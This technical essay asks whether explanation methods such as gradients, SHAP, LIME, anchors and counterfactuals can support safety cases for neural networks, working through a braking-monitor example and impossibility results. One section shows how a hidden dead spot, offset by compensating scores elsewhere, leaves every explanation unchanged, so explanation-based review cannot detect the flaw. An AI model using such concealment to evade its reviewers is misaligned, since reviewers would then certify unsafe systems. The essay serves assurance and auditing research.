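# Whether explanations of individual decisions can support safety claims about neural networks

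## Safety claims and the explanations offered for them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to say in ordinary terms why the network classified one X-ray as showing a tumour and the next as healthy. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an account of a single output from a trained network, such as a map of the pixels that mattered or the smallest change to a loan application that would have got it approved. These accounts are called post-hoc explanations because a separate method produces them after training.

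A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm under stated operating conditions, meaning the range and frequency of inputs and situations it will meet in use. Most of those inputs have not yet occurred when somebody has to decide whether to deploy the system, whereas an explanation starts from an output the system has already produced. Safety engineers have nonetheless proposed explanations as evidence of safety. Judging that proposal requires knowing exactly what the claim covers and what the explanation measures.

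### Safety cases and the scope of a claim

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a developer sets out its safety claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Developers in those industries used to provide assurance by following fixed design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that this made them examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

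The main claim in a safety case must be about outcomes, namely that the risk of harm stays below some limit. Showing that the design follows a standard or that the developer ran the best available tests is not enough. In a sample claim from Buhl and colleagues for a general-purpose AI model, the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks the main claim into narrower ones that together imply it, and these are supported by evidence such as evaluation results and reports from outside testers. Critics object that an adequate safety case is very hard to write and review, so the document may give people false reassurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

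An explanation of one output can enter a safety case only as evidence, so a reviewer has to ask which of the narrow claims it supports. Suppose a vehicle has a braking monitor with two inputs, the closing speed $x_1$ and the distance $x_2$ to the object ahead, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The monitor computes a score $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ and brakes whenever $f$ is positive. Suppose also that the two inputs vary independently and uniformly over their range. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.8, so the monitor brakes. This formula is short enough to understand without a post-hoc method, so anyone can check an explanation of the monitor against the monitor itself.

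People can make claims of four different scopes about it.

- A single-decision claim concerns why the system gave one particular output, for instance that the monitor braked at (0.6, 0.4) mainly because the closing speed was above average.
- A neighbourhood claim covers all inputs within a stated distance of one input. "The monitor brakes everywhere within 0.3 of (0.6, 0.4)" is a neighbourhood claim, and a true one.
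- A failure-rate claim concerns how often the system fails under its operating conditions. The monitor brakes on exactly three quarters of uniformly distributed inputs, but that is not yet a failure rate. One would also need an independent standard for when the vehicle ought to brake, and the frequencies with which real traffic produces each combination of speed and distance.
- An all-inputs claim is that the system never does a stated thing on any permitted input. The monitor never stays silent when the closing speed exceeds 0.5, because $2x_1$ is then above 1 and $x_2$ cannot be.

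The sample objective about 1,000 deaths is a failure-rate claim. Deployment decisions generally depend on failure-rate or all-inputs claims, while common explanation methods start from single decisions.

### Explaining accidents and preventing them

Safety engineers want explanations for two different purposes. In *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward distinguishes retrospective understanding, which means working out what went wrong and why after a harmful action, from prospective understanding, which means trying to predict and prevent harm that has not happened. Priorities can differ between projects. One team may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, as Ward points out in *Interpretability requirements*. Another may be building a system for which no accident is permissible, and will put more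 weight on a model transparent enough for people to predict its future behaviour.

This distinction roughly matches the one between local explanations, which account for one output on one input, and global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over its whole range of inputs. Ward recommends local explanations for finding out why a system made a particular decision in an accident. Developers who want to know when undesirable behaviour will occur generally need global explanations, plus some local ones for edge cases.

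*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sets out what six groups of stakeholders in a machine-learning system need from explanations. Their requirements are listed below, without the names of the candidate methods.

| Who | Situation | When | Explanation of the model | Explanation of a single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving a system | Before deployment | Global | Not applicable |
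| Service provider | Deploying a system | Before deployment | Global | Not applicable |
| Accident investigator | Investigating an incident | After the incident | Global | Local |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Deciding with the system's advice | At the time of the decision | Global | Local |
| End user, such as a driver | Using the service | At the time of the decision | Not applicable | Local |
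| Person whom the prediction concerns | Challenging a decision | At the time of the decision | Not applicable | Local |

McDermid and colleagues' table does not list explanations of single predictions (local explanations) for the regulator, probably because no incident has occurred before deployment and so no particular output needs explaining. The accident investigator needs local explanations of the outputs that led to the harm, and also a global explanation to help recommend how to avoid another accident with the same system or a similar one. McDermid and colleagues describe the table as illustrative and not exhaustive. They base the underlying list of purposes on their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for empirical work to confirm it, so the table is only expert judgement.

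In a worked example, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient in intensive care would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. One reached 86.5% accuracy and the other 87.1%, a gap of one or two patients in a test set of 231. They then applied DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral reference input and assigns the difference to the input features. One network gave almost no importance to ethnicity, gender and age. The other gave more to age and gender and relied less on some measurements a clinician would consult, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues argue that a regulator choosing between the two networks should see this difference.

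McDermid and colleagues' table lists DeepLIFT as a method for explaining single predictions, but it can also help with approval when someone uses it to compare whole models. The comparison gives the regulator a question to put to the developer. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model that ignores a protected characteristic can still discriminate. They also accept DeepLIFT's numbers without checking that they are faithful, meaning that they match what the network actually computed. They suggest that, after deployment, local explanations of critical predictions could also be used to correct the safety case's assumptions.

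### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest local explanation is a derivative. For a score $f$ and an input $x$ with $n$ features, the gradient

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel of an image with one pass of back-propagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients in training. Researchers display the result as a saliency map, in which, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it, the brightest pixels are those where a small change would most change the prediction. Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. A common variant, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network instead: it averages the gradients over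 each channel of that layer, uses the averages as weights for adding the channels together, and keeps only the positive part, which yields a coarse heat map.

For the braking monitor, the gradient is (2, −1) at every input. Raising the closing speed by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising the distance by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. In a real network the gradient varies with the input, so its value at one input can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ appears irrelevant, even though only $x$ moved the output from 0 to 1.

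Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of information, and for images Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. In the example above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is one half and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. One explanation takes little computation, between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network's gradient.

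Integrated gradients is a feature attribution, a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The numbers are relative to a baseline input that someone has to choose. A black image is a conventional baseline, but it is not obviously neutral when the input shows a dark object on a dark road.

### Shapley values

Another family of attributions borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in a subset $S$ are known and the rest vary as they do in the data. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

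$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The attribution for feature $i$ is the change in expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee call these attributions SHAP values.

The monitor's two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. With neither known, the expected score is 0.5. Knowing only that the closing speed is 0.6 raises it to 0.7, and knowing only that the distance is 0.4 raises it to 0.6. With both known, the score is 0.8. Closing speed therefore adds 0.2 whether it comes first or second, and distance adds 0.1 in either position. Together they account for the whole difference between the average score of 0.5 and the actual score of 0.8.

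Distance has a gradient of −1 because more distance would lower the score, and a Shapley value of +0.1 because this object is nearer than average, which raised the score. Both values are correct, but a reviewer who reads each as "the importance of distance" will be confused. With a network of a million weights, the reviewer would have no formula at hand to explain the difference.

The Shapley values also depend on the background data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the same monitor is used on a motorway where the average closing speed is 0.7, and nothing else changes, the contribution of closing speed at (0.6, 0.4) changes from +0.2 to −0.2, even though the monitor makes the same decision. Anyone who uses SHAP values in a safety case therefore has to say which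 operating conditions the averages came from.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable: the contributions sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The theorem doesn't settle which attribution method to use, because other reasonable axioms lead to other methods. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller number, while a Shapley calculation from the same baseline splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

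Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for large inputs because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, estimates the values from a sample of subsets by weighted regression. It usually treats features as independent, so it evaluates the network on combinations of feature values that may never occur together. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some attributions are artefacts of these unnatural inputs.

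### Counterfactual explanations

A person refused a loan may care less about contributions than about what would have changed the answer. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually the nearest one found, for which the decision would have been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, offer the example of an applicant whose income was £30,000 and who would have received the loan at £45,000. To find such a point for a model $f$, an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

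$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pushes the output towards $y'$, more strongly as the software raises $\lambda$. The second term keeps the changed input close to the original, as measured by a distance $d$.

For the braking monitor, the nearest input at which it stops braking is (0.28, 0.56), at a straight-line distance of 0.36. If distance is instead the sum of the changes in the two features, the nearest such input is (0.2, 0.4), which has the same distance to the object but a much lower closing speed. Wachter and colleagues show that the choice of distance measure also changes the explanation for a small network that predicts law students' grades. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance score of 39, the network predicted slightly above-average results. With an unscaled distance, the explanation was that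 an average of 1.5 and a score of 38.4 would have lowered the prediction to the mean. After rescaling for the spread of each feature, those values became 3.0 and 34. An investigator who saw only the first explanation would think the prediction depended on past grades, but the second suggests that it depended on the entrance exam.

Because the monitor is linear and the calculation exact, its counterfactual also proves that no input closer than 0.36 can switch the brakes off. This inference does not hold for deep networks, because the search can stop at a point that is only locally the best. Wachter and colleagues therefore restart the search from several random positions and keep the closest result, but a nearer point may still exist. For images, the nearest point is often useless to a human reader, since the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small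 to see that flip the label.

According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but the decision may also have depended on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual exposes only some of the facts on which a decision depended. They expect large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions at finding systematic bias. The same two monitors could also share every number given so far at (0.6, 0.4) and behave differently elsewhere.

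### LIME and anchors

Both remaining methods probe the model by sampling variations of the input. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a complex one, in the vicinity of one input. The software first converts the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then deletes random selections of parts, runs the network on each altered version $z$, and fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs:

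$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ records which parts are present, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts with a non-zero weight. The explanation is the list of weights in $g$. The user sets the width $\sigma$, which determines how quickly $\pi_x$ falls with distance from the original.

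LIME can expose a flaw in a classifier before anyone deploys it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the class in the training data but had no valid connection to it. This single explanation was enough to discredit the accuracy figure. If it had listed sensible words instead, it would have established very little about the other posts. Ribeiro and colleagues write that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", and they distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. To decide whether to trust a model, they propose that people inspect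 explanations for a representative selection of cases.

Nothing in a LIME explanation marks where it stops applying. In a follow-up, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explained a network that judges the sentiment of film reviews. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gave the word "not" a positive influence. A reader who carries that over to a sentence with "not good" will predict the wrong answer. Anchors replace the weights with a rule. A rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ is an anchor if

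$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\bigr] \ge \tau$$

that is, if the network gives the same output on at least a share $\tau$ of the variations $z$ that satisfy the rule. This share is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.95. The rule's coverage is the share of all variations to which it applies. The algorithm starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, sampling until it is confident that the precision is high enough. For the film review it arrives at "contains *not* and *bad*".

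An anchor comes closer to a safety claim than any other local explanation because it explicitly covers untested inputs, but its reliability depends heavily on the precision threshold. For the braking monitor, "closing speed above 0.5" guarantees braking and covers half of all inputs. "Closing speed above 0.32" covers 68% of them with a precision just over 95%. The method maximises coverage among rules that pass the threshold, so at a 95% threshold it favours the looser rule, even though the monitor does not trigger braking for nearly one in twenty of the inputs that satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues also measure precision on artificial variations, which they admit are quite unrealistic for images, rather than on the inputs the deployed system will receive. Precision measures agreement with the network's own output, whether or not that output is correct, so an anchor around a mistaken decision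 describes when the network will repeat the mistake.

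## What one explanation proves about the rest of the network

A second braking monitor could be identical to the first except in one small square of its input space. Where the closing speed $x_1$ is between 0.90 and 0.95 and the distance $x_2$ is between 0.05 and 0.10, its score is −1 and it never brakes. The square holds 0.25% of uniformly distributed inputs, but these are among the most dangerous, with an object very close and approaching at nearly top speed. The claim that the monitor always brakes at closing speeds above 0.5 is true of the first monitor but false of the second.

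At (0.6, 0.4) the two monitors have almost the same explanations. Both have a gradient of (2, −1). The nearest input at which the brakes stay off is also the same, (0.28, 0.56), because that point is 0.36 away and the nearest corner of the square is 0.42 away. The rule "closing speed above 0.5" has a precision of 99.5% for the flawed monitor, so it still qualifies as an anchor at a 95% threshold.

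Shapley values do change, since they depend on the average score over all inputs, and the square lowers that average from 0.500 to 0.493. Closing speed's contribution rises from 0.200 to about 0.203, and distance's from 0.100 to about 0.103. A reviewer who has only the flawed monitor can't compare these values with the originals, so 0.203 would not look odd. A developer could also cancel the change by raising the score by 2.775 in another square of the same size where the monitor already brakes, such as at closing speeds of 0.70 to 0.75 and distances of 0.05 to 0.10. The average would return to 0.500, and the Shapley values at (0.6, 0.4) would exactly match those of the original monitor.

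All these explanations of the flawed monitor are faithful. But they would also fit a monitor with no flaw, so they are not evidence that the flaw is absent.

### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this kind of comparison into a definition. Suppose a reviewer knows beforehand only that the network computes some function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, for instance the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The reviewer then sees the network's output at an input $x_0$, followed by an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$. Two sets describe what is still possible at each stage:

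$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Günther and colleagues measure complexity with a standard quantity from learning theory, the Rademacher complexity:

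$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\; \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

To compute it, we draw $n$ inputs $x_i$ at random from the data and toss a fair coin for each, writing $\sigma_i = 1$ for heads and $\sigma_i = -1$ for tails. We then look for the function in the class whose outputs best match the tosses. For outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 if the class can match any sequence of tosses, and 0 if it contains only one function, because that function's matches and mismatches cancel out on average. The complexity therefore measures how much the network's behaviour on typical inputs could still vary, given what the reviewer knows.

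An explanation can exclude some functions and still be uninformative. For example, a decision tree of depth three has constant output within each of a few boxes, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the edges of the boxes. A reviewer who learns that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero can exclude only the trees with an edge running exactly through $x_0$, which leaves the complexity of the remaining set unchanged. Faithfulness does not make an explanation informative either, because an "explanation" that just repeats the output is perfectly faithful and excludes nothing.

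Gradients are uninformative over the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. Given the $n$ random inputs and their coin tosses, let $g$ be the function that fits the tosses best among those with the right output at $x_0$. With probability 1, none of the inputs is $x_0$, so some small region around $x_0$ contains none of them. We can bend $g$ inside this region until its gradient at $x_0$ equals that of $f$, without changing $g$ elsewhere. The bent function has the right output and gradient at $x_0$, and it fits the coin tosses as well as $g$ does. Since this works for every such draw, knowing the gradient does not reduce the complexity at all. The argument holds even for functions that stay within a tiny margin of a straight line, provided they can vary steeply inside that margin.

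The same limit applies to SHAP, even though it averages the model's output over large parts of the input space. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the overall average of $f$ and on its values at inputs that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match the coin tosses using boxes so small that they avoid all those inputs and hardly affect the average. The rest of the tree can then produce whatever SHAP values the reviewer has seen. The compensating square in the flawed monitor is a simple case of this construction.

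The table collects the main results of Günther and colleagues.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-variable trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
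| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | None of the classes studied | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual found by a search | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a known limit on their slope, if the score at the counterfactual is also given |
| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | None of the classes studied | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

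An anchor with perfect precision, or a counterfactual proven to be the nearest, guarantees the network's decision throughout a region with positive probability. Such explanations are therefore informative even over very rich function classes. Software rarely establishes perfect precision or proves that a counterfactual is the nearest, because it relies on sampling and local search.

For gradients, a limit on the slope of $f$ does not suffice. The slope must also change slowly, so that for some constant $\beta$

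$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \beta\,\|x - y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. The braking monitor shows what such a constant is worth. Its score at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.8 and its gradient there has length $\sqrt{5}$, so at distance $r$ the score is at least $0.8 - \sqrt{5}\,r - \beta r^2/2$. If a reviewer knows that $\beta$ is 0, meaning that the monitor is linear, the brakes must work at every input less than 0.36 away. With $\beta = 10$ the guaranteed radius falls to 0.23, and with $\beta = 1{,}000$ to 0.04. The gradient is the same in all three cases. How large a neighbourhood claim it supports depends on $\beta$, which the reviewer has to learn from somewhere else.

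A developer can also add the missing information to the explanation by certifying that the gradient stays nearly constant within a stated distance of $x_0$. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this certificate is informative over all differentiable functions with bounded slopes.

The definition is easy to satisfy because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The explanations in the middle column of the table fail even this weak test, which makes the negative results stronger. More explanations of the same type do not help. With gradients, one can change the function around each of a thousand explained inputs as easily as around one.

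### What an attribution implies about the explained input

These theorems are about behaviour at other inputs. Even if attributions are only meant to describe one decision, users normally want to conclude something from them, such as whether a higher income would have helped an applicant or whether a diagnosis depended on a watermark in the X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether SHAP and integrated gradients support such conclusions close to the explained input.

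Integrated gradients and SHAP share two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and a baseline output, which for SHAP is an average over many inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Both properties sound reassuring, and advocates of these methods often cite them as advantages.

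Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the output responds when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$, for example that it rises and that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that the user keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second is true, that the user rejects the first. For any complete and linear attribution method and any way of reading its numbers,

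$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its average output over the baseline. Changing the model's outputs far from $x$ can therefore give a feature any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near $x$. So a feature can have the same attribution in two models even if, near $x$, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. The theorem requires that the class of possible models include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and that the baseline include some inputs outside the interval of interest.

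The original braking monitor shows that a zero attribution does not mean a feature is irrelevant. When closing speed is at its average of 0.5, its Shapley value is 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, yet the score rises by 0.02 whenever the speed rises by 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues made this mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on survival.

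A plain gradient does better here because, for a sufficiently small change in the feature, it always distinguishes models that respond to the change from models that do not. Its lack of completeness is an advantage for this purpose, because its value does not depend on what the model does at a distant baseline.

Repeated runs of the model can settle questions about larger changes. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a feature affects the output at all when it moves by up to $\delta$, and knows that the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output shifts by at least $\varepsilon$ at some point inside the interval, it must also shift by some amount for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. One random trial therefore detects the dependence with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and the probability that $n$ trials all miss it is at most

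$$\left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the peak lies at the end of the interval, the detection probability per trial can be half as large. With $L = 1$, a feature change of up to 5% and an output change of 1%, five trials have about a 92% chance of detecting the dependence. The test never produces a false positive, because a model that doesn't use the feature gives the same output every time.

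This brute-force approach takes a lot of computation when several features have to change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, with the same percentages, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a reviewer needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model. That is practical for a fast classifier, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

LIME and Kernel SHAP also need enough runs of the model. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) analyse these runs as messages sent through a noisy communication channel. They find that with some numbers of runs, the outputs contain enough information to identify the important parts of the input, but the regression procedures used by such methods still fail to recover them. Dividing an image into finer patches makes the explanation harder to recover, and if the model is noisy or non-linear enough, a fine-grained explanation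 cannot be recovered at all.

### Simple explanations and small regions

A different limit applies to an explanation offered as a stand-in for the whole network, such as a short rule list. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the network's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also compute the network's outputs, contradicting the assumption that the network needs a longer one.

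The theorem does not determine how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how badly. The formula $2x_1 - x_2$ describes the flawed monitor correctly on 99.75% of uniformly distributed inputs, but the inputs it gets wrong are exactly those that would cause a collision. An explanation of another network might be wrong only in the sixth decimal place. The theorem also allows that a network with millions of weights may compute something simple and so have a short, perfect description. Nobody can calculate in general whether a network has one, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

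Local explanations avoid this limit by covering less of the input space. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, even a constant is accurate to within $\delta$ across a region of radius at most $\delta/L$. For the original monitor, "the score is about 0.8" is accurate to within 0.1 at every point within 0.045 of (0.6, 0.4). Rao also argues that the length of a local explanation grows only logarithmically as the region widens. But the proof omits the length needed to record the network's value in each part of a wider region, so only the result for very small regions is established.

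Explanations that cover only small regions are hard to check when someone else supplies them. A company might tell a regulator that its hiring software decided on qualifications when it used less acceptable criteria. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who receives a random sample of inputs, with the decision on each and an explanation of it. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the network's decisions inside that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the explanations are wrong on more than a tolerated share of their region.

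To test a rule, the auditor needs other sampled inputs that fall inside its region, so the data required is roughly inversely proportional to $\lambda$, the probability that a random input lands in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with much less data, every auditing method gives a badly wrong estimate for some combination of network and explanations at least a third of the time, and that with somewhat more data, a simple method succeeds. An auditor could quickly check the rule "the monitor brakes whenever the closing speed exceeds 0.5", which covers half of all inputs.

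With many input features, the region an explanation covers can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. In 20 dimensions that share is less than one in a billion, so an auditor would expect to examine more than a billion decisions before finding one that tests the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same problem for images, where a pixel map made for one photograph is unlikely to predict the decision on any other. Shapley values fall outside their framework because a list of contributions does not specify a region or a rule that an auditor could test.

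These limits apply to an auditor who cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who can choose them, or inspect the network's weights, can place test points directly inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can verify explanations of complex systems. A safety reviewer can realistically demand that access, because the developer wants approval and the reviewer can refuse it.

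### Are trained networks exempt?

Critics can reply that such theorems describe the worst case. Training does not pick functions at random from all differentiable functions, and a network trained on sensible data will usually behave sensibly between its training examples. Someone would have to act maliciously to bend a function around one point so that its gradient looks right, or to hide a dead spot in a braking monitor and adjust the scores elsewhere to cover it up.

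The results of Günther and colleagues depend on what the reviewer already knows, which can include how the network was trained and on what data. If someone could describe the class of functions that this training procedure produces, explanations might be informative over that class. Günther and colleagues point out that engineers have built image classifiers with high accuracy and low curvature, but they leave open how small $\beta$ would have to be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

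But the reviewer can use such a restriction only if the developer, who bears the burden of proof in a safety case, has shown that the network is smooth or otherwise simple. Ordinary training does not ensure this. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so their decisions can change over tiny distances. Researchers have also trained networks to contain hidden faults in experiments, so such faults are not limited to functions that mathematicians have constructed.

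Bilodeau and colleagues give more direct evidence, first calculating how often attributions mislead on average in a simple class of one-variable models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that at $x = 1$ the attribution and the slope have different signs for between a quarter and a half of the models, if the baseline is centred on zero and widely spread. Other baselines can give much lower rates. With $n = 2$ and a baseline whose mean is 0.8 and whose mean square is 0.7, the same calculation gives about 6%. The average rate can therefore be low, but a user can't tell what it is without knowing the models and the baseline in some detail.

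Their experiments use networks trained in the usual way on eight standard datasets. Five are tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three contain small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and compared this with what a user would conclude from the attribution. One task was to tell whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and the other was to tell whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

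SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input) sometimes did much better than guessing, but in many cases did not. On the images, no method did noticeably better than chance. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way of knowing the right one in advance.

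These experiments weaken the reply considerably, because nobody designed the networks to mislead. But the networks were small, and each test on images concerned a single pixel, whereas people usually read attribution maps by region. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still show correctly that the network relied on the background. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. That would fit the conjecture Günther and colleagues started from, that a function with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple.

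The reply is therefore only partly right. The theorems do not prove that explanations of trained networks are worthless, and for simple tabular models a gradient can be a decent guide to how the model behaves on nearby inputs. But a developer who wants to use an explanation as evidence about untested inputs needs a further premise about the network that the explanation does not provide.

### Refuting a claim and proving it

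Suppose an engineer tries the flawed monitor at (0.92, 0.07) and it does not brake. This output alone refutes the claim that the monitor always brakes at closing speeds above 0.5, but explanations help diagnose the fault. The gradient at this input is (0, 0), so small changes in speed and distance do not affect the score, and the nearest input at which the monitor brakes is only 0.02 away. Both facts suggest a small, isolated fault rather than a formula that is wrong everywhere.

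Suppose the engineer collects gradients at a thousand inputs outside the square, where the monitor behaves correctly. All of them are (2, −1), the same as the original monitor's gradients at those inputs. The gradients therefore cannot show which of the two monitors is in the car, however many the engineer collects outside the square. Explanations of correct decisions could prove the claim about all inputs only if each came with a guarantee for a region around its input, such as a certified neighbourhood, and the regions together covered every permitted input.

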